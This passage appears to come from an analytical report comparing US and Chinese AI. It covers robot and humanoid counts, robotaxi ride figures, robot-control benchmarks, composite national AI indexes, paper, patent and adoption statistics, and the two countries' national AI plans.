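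Even within one version, the gap depends on how long the models are allowed to work. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which is below K3.1 Pro's 46. The highest setting costs about $10 per task and the lowest about $1.

EconoTimes also reports a lag of 93 days for K3.1 Pro, from Artificial Analysis's separate Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale. Both this lag and the score gap of 18 to 19 points can be correct because they measure different things. The article does not name the US model that K3.1 Pro had matched, so readers cannot check whether it was the best one available 93 days earlier.

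## Robots and driverless cars

Commentators most often credit China with a lead in embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine such as a robot or a car. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes a "sizable advantage" and attributes it to China's overlapping hardware industries and cheap manufacturing. Those are good reasons to expect China to make many machines, but they don't show how well the machines' software works. Neither does the usual evidence for the lead, which is a count of machines.

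### Industrial robots

Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. China installed 59% of them, about nine times as many as the United States. The last column of the table comes from an earlier round of IFR data, with the US figure from Wiley Industry News' *Growth of the U.S. Robotics Industry and New National Robotics Strategies* (2026).

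| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots in use per 10,000 factory workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 449 |

The United States ranks above China in robots per worker, although China's total is higher. That total is high largely because China has so much manufacturing. Its electronics industry alone installed 96,400 robots in 2025 (Xinhua, *China remains world's largest industrial robot market*, 2026), two and a half times as many as all US industries combined.

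The number of robots per worker does not measure AI capability either. South Korea has about seven times China's density, but few people would rank it above China in AI. The reported densities also change between editions. IFR's *Press Releases* put South Korea's density at 1,066 in November 2026, although the country had kept installing about 30,000 robots a year.

Neither column shows what controls the robots. Traditional robots run fixed programs for fixed tasks, as Stanford HAI explains, and such programs fail when the setting changes from day to day. A country's total rises by 100 whether a factory buys 100 arms that weld the same seam along the same path all year or 100 arms that use cameras and a learned model to pick mixed parts out of a bin.

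The installation count also includes imports. Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots that China installed in 2025, and foreign suppliers the other 159,000. The Chinese-made robots alone outnumber all US installations by five to one, so China is a strong producer. But demand affects the figures as much as supply. IFR expects China's ageing population and labour shortages to keep driving its purchases. A country with excellent robot software and plenty of cheap labour might install very few robots.

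### Humanoid robots

Humanoids look like a better indicator of AI, since legs and hands give a machine little advantage over a simple arm unless its software can adapt to new situations. China dominates this market even more. GDN Online reports that the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than 97% of them from Chinese makers. Makers in all other countries combined shipped fewer than 600. In 2025, the US makers Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*.

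The totals are much less certain than the Chinese share. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* puts worldwide shipments for the same six months at more than 22,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a Chinese industry alliance's count of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that another Chinese industry body counted over 40,000. Analysts may disagree about whether, for example, a robot with two arms and wheels is a humanoid. Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) warns that many estimates rely on the companies' own figures. By Counterpoint Research's count, shipments passed 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest makers were all Chinese.

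More than 60% of the humanoids in Counterpoint Research's half-year count went to entertainment, performance, data production and research. Manufacturing and logistics took 13% and 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Chinese factories installed that many industrial robots every four days in 2025. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%. This is compatible with Counterpoint's breakdown only if "commercial" includes uses such as robots hired for shows.

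A humanoid may also work without much AI. Stanford HAI reports that the Chinese maker AgiBot runs about 100 humanoids by remote control for up to 17 hours a day, mainly to record training data. Some humanoids are also cheap enough for a university or an events company to buy without expecting them to do useful work. The cheapest model from Unitree, another Chinese maker, costs $4,900.

Records of robots at work are better evidence of capability than shipment counts. A Figure 02 robot spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour. If analysts had records like this for many robots, along with the number of errors and human interventions, they could compare the countries' robot software. But Stanford HAI found that most companies describe delivery plans and intended uses instead of providing verified operating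 data.

### Driverless taxis in the same unit

Driverless taxis avoid some of these problems because every ride requires the software to deal with real traffic. Stanford HAI gives figures for Waymo, the largest US service, and Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese company Baidu, but one figure is a weekly rate and the other is a yearly total.

| | Waymo | Apollo Go |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | about 450,000 trips a week in late 2025 | about 11 million fully driverless rides in 2025 |
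| Rides per week | 450,000 | 212,000 on average |
| Rides per year | 23 million at that weekly rate | 11 million |

Measured in the same unit, Waymo leads Apollo Go by about two to one. The published figures, 11 million for Apollo Go and 450,000 for Waymo, are in different units and can make Apollo Go look far ahead.

That ratio is too high, because Waymo's figure comes from the end of a year of fast growth and Apollo Go's is an average over the whole year. Waymo did not provide 23 million rides in 2025. Apollo Go was growing quickly as well, from 4 million rides in 2024 to 11 million in 2025, a factor of 2.75. If its weekly rides grew at a constant percentage rate, the rate at the end of the year was

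212,000 × ln(2.75) / (1 − 1/2.75) ≈ 340,000 a week.

Waymo's figure would then be about a third higher than Apollo Go's, instead of double. This is a rough estimate, because Apollo Go had grown much more slowly in 2024 and the 11 million is itself estimated from Baidu's financial reports.

Two services that provide the same number of rides may still differ in ability. A ride may be a short trip along wide, straight roads or a long one through a crowded centre. Waymo's trips took place in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Stanford HAI notes that driverless services have so far operated mostly in areas with good weather, with people off-site who can take over when necessary. If one service needs such help every 50 kilometres and another every 5,000, the second has much better software, but counting rides would not reveal the difference.

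The most useful way to compare countries' driverless cars would be by the number of serious crashes per million kilometres on similar roads. The public data that Stanford HAI found is concentrated in the United States, and Apollo Go is one of the few Chinese services that publish even detailed ride numbers. These differences in reporting make it hard to tell which country's cars are safer.

Comparing two companies also leaves out each country's other robotaxi services, such as WeRide and Pony.ai in China and Zoox and Tesla in the United States. Ride totals also depend on permits. At the time of the Stanford HAI report, California's regulator had not approved Tesla to carry passengers autonomously, so Tesla could have had capable software but no autonomous passenger rides there. Brookings, which credits China with the overall advantage in physical AI, writes that Waymo and Tesla are "widely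 regarded as global leaders in autonomous driving".

### Testing control software directly

The best comparison would give American and Chinese control software the same robot and the same tasks. Stanford HAI describes one test that came close, ResponsibleRobotBench, which has 23 tasks involving electrical, fire, chemical and human-related hazards. A task counts as solved only if the robot completes it safely. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.40, while Alibaba's Qwen-72B, the best open-weight model in the test, scored 0.35. The American models did better, but the models are now old, and the comparison pairs a closed US flagship with an open-weight Chinese model, a mismatch also found in the language benchmarks.

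More recent tests put general-purpose models in charge of robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten simulated household and industrial tasks. A model practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes. The top three models, all American, were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (71.0 out of 100), Claude Fable 5.2 (57.5) and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol (53.7). The simulated robot, a Unitree G1, is Chinese. If an American laboratory bought a real G1 and used Astra to run it, the statistics would still count the robot as a Chinese shipment.

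The scores varied greatly by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and most could usually play a melody on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

Ember-0, a test from the robotics company XDOF, uses real two-armed robots. Ifeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra Deals Another Blow to Embodied Models* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials across 16 tasks and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

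These robot results take far more effort to produce than text benchmark scores. XDOF repeats each task 30 times on six workstations, and people then label every slip and collision. Even with 30 trials, if a model succeeds in half of them, the margin of error for that task is about 18 percentage points either way. Robot trials are also harder to repeat exactly, because an object such as a towel never lies in quite the same position twice, whereas a laboratory can rerun a written exam thousands of times with identical questions.

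A control model trained on one company's robot arms may do badly on another's because the joints, cameras or grippers differ. A test on American arms could therefore put Chinese models at a disadvantage, and vice versa. Such a test would lack measurement invariance, as an English-only exam does, but translation could not fix the problem.

Simulation makes tests repeatable, but scores from different simulations can differ greatly. Stanford HAI's list of highlights contrasts 89.4% success in simulation with 12% on "real household tasks", though the body of the same chapter shows that both figures come from simulations. The 89.4% is the best result on RLBench, which has 18 short tasks, such as picking up or stacking objects, with 100 demonstrations of each. The 12% is the best result on BEHAVIOR-1K, where a simulated robot moves around a home and does long activities that people said they wanted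 robots to do.

Task length alone could produce a contrast this large. If a robot completes each step 89.4% of the time and a household activity has 19 such steps, it finishes the whole activity 0.894^19, or about 12%, of the time. This is only an illustration, because the actual tests used different methods and tasks. But two countries with equally good robots could report 89% and 12% if one tested single steps and the other tested whole activities. Both scores would probably be lower in a real kitchen.

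### From language models to machines

How useful separate rankings for chatbots and robots are depends on how much skill carries over from one to the other. Engineers have been trying to transfer it since at least 2022. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces the history from SayCan, a Google system in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps. Other software had to turn steps such as "pick up a rag" into movements, which proved harder.

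In 2023 Google took a language model that could interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model, or VLA. It receives an instruction and a camera image and outputs the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. RT-2 handled new situations fairly well, which suggests that knowledge from text and images helped. Its largest version could issue only one to three commands a second.

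GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is stronger evidence because it controls robot arms without special training for robots. Williams reports that it briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5 from the US company Physical Intelligence. Toropov's study for the data company Toloka, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026), compared ways of using Astra. When Astra judged the movements from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of trials on a test of selecting objects, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose ready-made movements from written descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of trials on an easier test. Much of the skill that carries over to robots therefore seems to be visual and spatial.

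Artificial Analysis's results also suggest that general ability does not carry over completely to controlling robots. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best US score on the company's general index but trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 13.5 points at controlling the humanoid. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, but when GPT-6 Astra came out, Williams also noticed that it was unusually strong at 3D modelling.

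Touch and speed remain serious limits. In one set of trials, with 20 attempts at each task, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl 19 times but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice, according to *The OpenAI of Robotics Turns Out to Be OpenAI Itself?* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Astra chose positions for the gripper, and a separate program calculated the joint movements. When Astra controlled a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, it kept up for only five seconds.

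A later Huxiu article, *Astra's Shock Wave and the Embodied AI Industry's 50 Days* (2026), reports that Astra takes 18.56 seconds to make a single decision. A part-loading station on a BMW production line has a 37-second cycle, long enough for about two decisions. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra would not take over everything in robotics, because it is too slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on board a robot.

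A slow model can still help a fast one. In an experiment that Huxiu describes, Astra reviewed the actions that a vision-language-action model (VLA) proposed, and the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% without new training. Combinations like this make it harder to attribute a robot's skill to one country, because the body and the VLA might be Chinese and the reviewing model American.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said that a GPT model had controlled one of his company's robots without any extra training, and that his biggest past mistake was not believing enough in AI. He predicted that OpenAI's next generation of models might solve much of embodied AI in 2027. If he is right, an American lead in general-purpose models would also become a lead in robot software, even if nearly every robot still came from China. Chinese developers could use their own general-purpose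 models, but then their lag in language and reasoning would affect robots too. On Ember-0, where the best score doubled in two months, a six-month lag could mean a large difference in performance.

Machines could also influence models. Stanford HAI calls data the biggest constraint on robot models, because each piece requires either a robot performing a task or a detailed simulation. AgiBot's 100 remotely controlled humanoids could record up to 1,700 hours of data a day. Astra's results show that a model can learn to choose and place objects without such recordings, so they are less valuable for simple tasks. They may still be hard to replace for tasks that depend on touch, such as fitting a puzzle piece into its slot.

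## National rankings built from papers, patents and adoption

Composite rankings combine dozens of measures of things such as research papers, investment and laws into one AI score for each country. They cover many more countries than tests of frontier models do, because few countries have a company that builds such models but most have universities and investors.

### How a composite ranking works

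Stanford HAI publishes one of the best-known rankings, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool. The edition described in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) ranked 36 countries for 2023, using 42 indicators in eight groups called pillars. The paper defines vibrancy as the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country, which is broader than capability.

Papers and dollars have different units, so the first step puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

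score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

In 2023 the United States produced 61 notable AI models and China 15. If the lowest country produced none, the United States scores 100 and China 25. The tool then takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and then of the pillars.

This rescaling makes every country's score depend on the leader's raw figure. If the United States had produced 122 notable models, China's 15 models would have earned it a score of 12 instead of 25. A falling score is therefore weak evidence that a country has declined.

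The table shows the pillar weights in the 2024 edition, with one indicator from each pillar and its share of the total score.

| Pillar | Weight | Example of an indicator | Indicator's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28.6% | Notable models | 3.7% |
| Economy | 22.9% | Private investment in AI | 3.6% |
| Infrastructure | 17.1% | Internet speed | 3.7% |
| Policy and governance | 11.4% | Having a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
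| Responsible AI | 5.7% | Papers on the subject at the NeurIPS conference | 1.2% |
| Education | 5.7% | Number of AI degree programmes in English | 2.6% |
| Public opinion | 5.7% | Tone of social media posts about AI | 2.2% |
| Diversity | 2.9% | Gender balance among AI workers | 2.9% |

So a country earns more points for having a national AI strategy than for producing the most notable models in the world. Four senior members of the Stanford team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median. The team considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them low weights because the data covered some countries much better than others.

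Where a country has no data for an indicator, the tool gives it the median value of all countries. Five indicators, worth about a tenth of the total, come from LinkedIn, which has far more members in some countries than in others. The team considered including the share of businesses that use AI, but the available surveys covered too few countries.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose country A scores 80 for research and 40 for its AI economy, and country B scores 50 and 75.

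| Weight of research | Weight of economy | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 64 | 60 | A |
| 40% | 60% | 56 | 65 | B |

Country A leads whenever research makes up more than about 54% of the score. If A were ahead on both measures, no weighting could reverse the order, so a ranking is most secure where one country leads in nearly everything.

Fattorini and colleagues did not publish a systematic test of other weights, though readers can change the weights on the tool's website. They warn that small changes can considerably shift the rankings of countries in the middle of the table, where scores are close. The United States led China by about 30 points for 2023, while only 9 points separated the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth.

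The Global AI Vibrancy Tool's sub-indices, which each use only some of its indicators, give an idea of how much rankings depend on which indicators are counted. For 2023, India ranked third for innovation, Luxembourg for economic competitiveness, and Belgium for policy and public engagement. Adjusted for population, the full index ranked Luxembourg first, Singapore second and the United States third. An early description of the tool, which Swannell quotes in *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, called single rankings "notoriously tricky" and left readers to choose their own settings.

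Redesigning an index can change its rankings as much as changing the weights. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and shortened the list of indicators. The 2024 edition had ranked the United Kingdom third and India fourth for 2023. The 2025 release ranked them sixth and seventh for the same year, according to Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool*. The article describes India's move from seventh to third as a notable leap, but India had already ranked fourth under the earlier method.

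### Two indexes, two gaps

The 2025 release gives the United States 78.60 points and China 36.95, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US*. A Chinese state institute that works with Peking University publishes a similar index, with 41 indicators for 46 countries. That index gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49, according to Liu's *Global AI Innovation Index Report 2026 Released* (2026).

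Both indexes rank the US first and China second, and they give the US almost the same score, but the gap is 42 points in Stanford's index and 18 in the Chinese one. Each gap depends on which indicators the makers chose and how they rescaled them, so neither is the true size of the American lead. In the Chinese index, the third-place country scores about 40 points, more than China does in Stanford's.

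The two indexes also seem to show different trends. In the Chinese index, the US lead over China narrowed from 22 points for 2023 to 18 for 2025, as China gained ground in patents per person, influential models and open-source activity. In Stanford's published scores, the US lead grew from 30 points for 2023 to 42 for 2024, but the redesign came between the two, so the increase may not be real.

### Counting notable models

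Rankings based on a single count avoid the problem of choosing weights. The count closest to capability is the number of notable models. Epoch AI selects these models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports 50 such models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea.

The totals change as Epoch AI adds models it had missed. Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter now gives 59 and 35 for the two leading countries. The ratio between them has hardly changed, so the comparison is more stable than either total.

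A count of notable models is a poor measure of their quality. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025 and DeepSeek had 4, which mainly shows that OpenAI released more of them. A country with one outstanding model would rank below a country with five moderately good ones.

Assigning a model to a country is also hard. For a country to receive credit, at least one of the model's authors must work at an institution based there. Google had 12 notable models in 2025, and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, but the United Kingdom received credit for only one model in total. The American total almost certainly includes some British work.

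### Counting papers

Paper counts show how much research a country's institutions publish. In 2024 China produced 17.8% of the world's AI papers, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. The country was unknown for 39.3% of papers, a sudden increase that Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the database. Among papers with a known country, China's share was 29%. The count includes only papers in English, so it excludes research that Chinese scientists publish in Chinese.

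The technology tracker run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, ranks countries in each of 74 fields by how many of the most-cited 10% of papers they produced over five years. *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, published by The Strategist on the institute's own website, reports that China led in 69 fields for 2021 to 2025. Natural language processing, the discipline behind chatbots, was one of three fields in which China had newly overtaken the United States.

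ASPI considers China at high risk of gaining a monopoly in a field if it publishes more than three times as many influential papers as the runner-up and has at least eight of the ten leading institutions. China now meets both conditions in machine learning. Yet the best US language models were still months ahead of the best Chinese ones in 2026, so a country can lead in papers by a wide margin and still trail in products. According to The Strategist, ASPI presents its tracker as a measure of research performance and an early sign of future capability.

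The choice of fields also affects the headline figure. Wang Yanbo, a science-policy researcher at the University of Hong Kong, points out in e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* that China is more likely to lead in new technologies, where it has concentrated its efforts, than in established ones such as chips. A list with more of the established technologies would probably have shown a smaller Chinese lead.

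Citations also take years to accumulate. In ASPI's five-year window, a paper from 2021 has had much more time to be cited than one from 2025, and research from 2021 predates ChatGPT.

More seriously for both counts, leading laboratories now publish less of their best work. Companies produced more than 90% of notable models in 2025, but they contributed only 6 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, down from 19 in 2022. A method that a company keeps secret earns no citations, however well it works. The number of top-100 papers with US authors fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while the Chinese number rose from 33 to 41. Some of the American decline may reflect companies' growing secrecy rather than weaker research.

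### Counting patents

Patents show where companies and universities seek legal protection for inventions. China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and the United States 12.1%. Patent rules differ between countries. If one patent office allows a company to protect an invention with three narrow patents and another requires one broad patent, the same invention adds three patents to the first country's total and one to the second's.

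Citations by later patents are a common measure of influence, and on this measure the order reverses. US patents receive 52% of citations to AI patents and Chinese patents receive 30%. Stanford HAI contrasts the 52% with the US share of grants, 12.1%, but the citation figure covers patents granted from 2010 to 2024, while the grant figure covers 2024 alone. In 2015 the United States still received 42.8% of grants, and those older patents have had more time to attract citations.

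The speed of citation gives some further evidence of American influence. About 19% of US patents remain uncited after ten years, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. But inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country, and citation habits vary, so these figures are an uncertain guide to quality.

### Which country is third?

India, South Korea and Canada can each claim a place just behind the two leaders, or even ahead of one of them.

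| Claimant | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| India | Third in the Vibrancy Tool for 2024, with 21.59 points; more AI papers than the United States | Not among the seven places in Stanford HAI's chart of notable models for 2025 |
| South Korea | Third in notable models in 2025; first in AI patents per person | Fourth in the Vibrancy Tool for 2024, with 17.24 points |
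| Canada | Second in a talent index from 2026 | One notable model in 2025 |

The case for ranking India highly rests on the size of its research and software community. ASPI also places India among the top five countries in 56 of the 74 technologies it tracks, compared with 40 for the United Kingdom and 36 for South Korea, but most of those technologies are outside AI.

South Korea has the best claim to third place if countries are ranked by the models they build. That claim depends heavily on one company, since LG AI Research alone had four notable models in 2025. In 2024 the country also received 14.3 AI patents per 100,000 inhabitants, twice China's rate. Per-capita rates can make very small countries look stronger than they are. Luxembourg came second with 12.3, which is only about 80 patents.

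Canada's case for a high ranking depends on talent. *Canada's AI talent advantage* (Sandle, 2026) reported in July that the country ranked third. In November, *Canada rises to second place in global AI talent ranking* described a new index that put it ahead of India, Germany and the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI's data on AI authors and inventors, which leave out China, show about 31,000 in Canada, fewer than in any of those three countries but more per inhabitant than in Germany or the United Kingdom.

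A company looking for engineers might start with India, while a government looking for a partner to build a large model might prefer South Korea.

### Do Chinese or American firms use AI more?

Adoption surveys measure who uses AI, regardless of which country developed it. In 2024 the US software company SAS reported that 83% of the Chinese organisations in its survey used generative AI, compared with 65% of the American ones. But a larger share of the American organisations had fully implemented it, 24% against 19%. The usage figures include organisations that are only trying out a chatbot.

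A survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in the same year gave the opposite order. In the results published in Stanford HAI's 2025 report, 82% of respondents in North America said their organisations used AI, compared with 75% in Greater China. McKinsey asked about AI of any kind, including older systems such as demand forecasting, while SAS asked about generative AI. The regions also differ, because Greater China includes Hong Kong and Taiwan.

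Official statistics can be far lower. The US Census Bureau found that about 5% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in early 2024, while SAS's figure for the US that year was 65%. The Census Bureau's figure had risen to about 9% by mid-2025.

Much of this difference comes from the samples. SAS questioned managers responsible for generative AI or data analysis, who are more likely to work where such projects exist. The Census Bureau surveys businesses of all sizes and counts each firm once, and most firms are small. In a hypothetical economy with 980 small firms, of which 5% use AI, and 20 large ones, of which 80% do, only 6.5% of firms use AI. But if the large firms employ half the workforce, about 42% of workers have an employer that uses it.

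The Census Bureau also asked a narrower question, which was whether a business uses AI to produce goods or services. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write job advertisements might answer no to that, but yes to a general question about AI. Comparing a survey of large Chinese companies with the Census Bureau's figure would therefore produce an enormous Chinese lead that is almost useless for comparing the two countries.

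Newer figures for individuals disagree too. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. Microsoft estimated that about 16% of working-age people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. Microsoft bases its estimates on activity on its own software, adjusts them for other devices, and may miss many people who use Chinese apps on their phones. China is well behind the United States on Microsoft's figures, but ahead if the Chinese center's figure is used for China instead.

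The surveys don't clearly show which country's firms use AI more. Researchers could make a better comparison by asking random samples of firms in both countries the same questions, including how many tasks they have handed over to AI, and reporting the results by firm size.

### Downloads of open-weight models

Download counts don't depend on survey wording, because a website records them automatically. Hugging Face, the largest public library of open-weight models, is the usual source. Longpre and colleagues, who supplied Stanford HAI's download data, found that Chinese developers' models accounted for about 17% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025, compared with just under 16% for American developers' models. Liu also reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads and in the number of new models other developers have built from them.

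These download figures are good evidence that developers around the world want to work with Chinese open-weight models, but much weaker evidence of how many people use them. A hospital may download a model once and run it for thousands of staff, while an automated test may download the same model every night without anyone reading its answers. Stanford HAI's series covers only the 200 most-downloaded models each week, which account for about half of all downloads, and it leaves out Chinese download sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

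Download counts cannot be compared directly with the use of closed models such as Claude and GPT, which the public cannot download. Their developers count users, requests or tokens, and no fixed rate converts downloads into any of these. A Chinese lead in downloads is therefore a lead only among open-weight models.

Traffic on a platform such as OpenRouter is measured in tokens for both open-weight and closed models, so the two can be compared in the same unit. But it leaves out people who use ChatGPT through OpenAI's own app and companies that run DeepSeek's models on their own servers. Either group could be much larger than the platform's customers. A full comparison would need token counts from the closed developers and from everyone who runs an open-weight model privately, and those private users have no reason to report them.

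## China's AI Plus plan and the claim of different races

The State Council, China's executive branch, set numerical targets for the spread of AI in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually known as the AI Plus plan. It completed the plan on August 21, 2025, and published it five days later. Many commentators infer from such policies that China and the United States are running different AI races. If they are right, chatbot rankings measure China against a goal it did not choose.

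### The AI Plus plan

The plan covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its proposals include crop breeding, medical diagnosis and care for the elderly. Its target is for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. For 2035 the plan describes an "intelligent economy and smart society" but gives no percentage.

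These targets are hard to check because the plan does not define the rate where it sets them. The rate could be a share of people, companies or devices. The plan's examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars and wearables with AI built in. Suppose a quarter of phone owners buy a new phone each year and every new phone has an AI assistant. After three years, 75% of phones would have an assistant, even if most owners never used it.

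The numbers have also changed in retelling. Froman writes in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* that China wants AI in 70% of key sectors by 2027, 90% by 2030 and 100% by 2035, and attributes these targets to the 14th Five-Year Plan. The first two figures match those in the AI Plus plan, but the plan applies them to devices and agents, not sectors.

Besides promoting adoption, the State Council promises in the plan to support basic theory, new model architectures, cheaper training and very large computing clusters. A follow-up plan for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University), includes selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

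### The American plan and the laboratories' aims

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) came out a month before the AI Plus plan. It says America must both have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and lead in applying them. It identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the main bottleneck.

| | US AI Action Plan | China's AI Plus plan |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Test zones with lighter rules, a "try-first" culture, no numerical target | Targets of 70% and 90% for devices and agents |
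| Physical machines | Investment in drones, self-driving cars and robots | Smart factories, vehicles, farm machinery and robots |
| Open models | Support for open-source and open-weight models | Support for open-source models, tools and communities |
| Computing power | Faster permits for data centres, a larger power grid | Very large clusters, a national computing network |
| Other countries | Exports of American hardware, models and software | Help for poorer countries to build up their own AI |

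Neither the policy chapters of the US plan nor the targets and section on models in the Chinese plan mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa finds "striking similarities" between the American plan and the Chinese five-year plan of March 2026, which incorporates AI Plus. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to speed up its development and spread. Chorzempa sees the state's role as the largest difference. Washington mainly wants to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing wants to organise computing power, data and chip supply itself.

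Leading American laboratories talk about AGI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a self-accelerating cycle in which AI that is good at coding and research helps produce the next generation of models. Sam Altman of OpenAI has set a 2028 target for fully automated AI that builds its own successor. In February 2026 he called AGI "a near-term thing", according to DigiChina.

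### The case for different races

Brookings argues that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, while American companies rely on scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced plans to spend a combined $650 billion on AI in 2026. Chinese companies have less money and fewer advanced chips, so they have worked harder at getting more from each chip.

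One of their methods is quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, but only about 500 at 4 bits. Moonshot AI applied quantization during training so that its model runs at 4 bits. Another method, mixture of experts, divides parts of the network into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. This lets the model store a great deal of knowledge while doing less computation per token.

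The argument about adoption starts with how quickly free, downloadable models can spread. Airbnb's chief executive has said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Brookings also points to phones, such as one from ByteDance and ZTE, with an assistant that operates apps by itself, although these phones have had trouble accessing major apps like WeChat.

Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, also argues that the dominant AI power may be the country whose systems the world uses, even if another country has the most powerful model. Froman raises a related doubt about the American goal of reaching AGI first. If the two countries reach it six months apart, it is unclear what the first could do in that time to gain a lasting advantage.

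The argument is strongest when it combines three points: China's government rewards deployment, its companies have adapted to scarce chips, and its factories can put AI into machines cheaply. A country in that position could rationally accept a model that is some months behind if it uses that model in more places. The score gap on Arena would then be a poor measure of China's success.

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes the same contrast as a stag hunt, the game theory problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together but each can catch a hare alone. Graylin sees the United States hunting the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares in manufacturing, health care and education. The analogy holds only if neither country can build superintelligence alone. Graylin's case for cooperation rests mostly on shared safety risks, which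 may be a good reason to work together but don't show that either country would fail to build it alone.

### CSET's reply

CSET agrees that American companies focus too narrowly on large language models, but it rejects the conclusion that China has given up on AGI. It argues that China is pursuing applications and AGI at the same time, by several routes. The CSET paper *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes several leading Chinese scientists who see no conflict between the two aims. They see a factory robot as both a useful product and a way for AI to learn about the world.

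Robots are therefore poor evidence for either side, because a Chinese robot programme fits CSET's view as well as it fits the view that China prefers practical uses to AGI. Statements by the people who run such programmes are more informative. Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, names three paths to AGI: models trained on large amounts of data, embodied models and brain emulation.

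### Large models and world models

A large language model learns mostly from a fixed collection of text. Training compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one and adjusts its weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2025 that the company had bet on three paths to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality, which means handling images and sound as well as text. The chief executive of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, considers AGI inherently multimodal.

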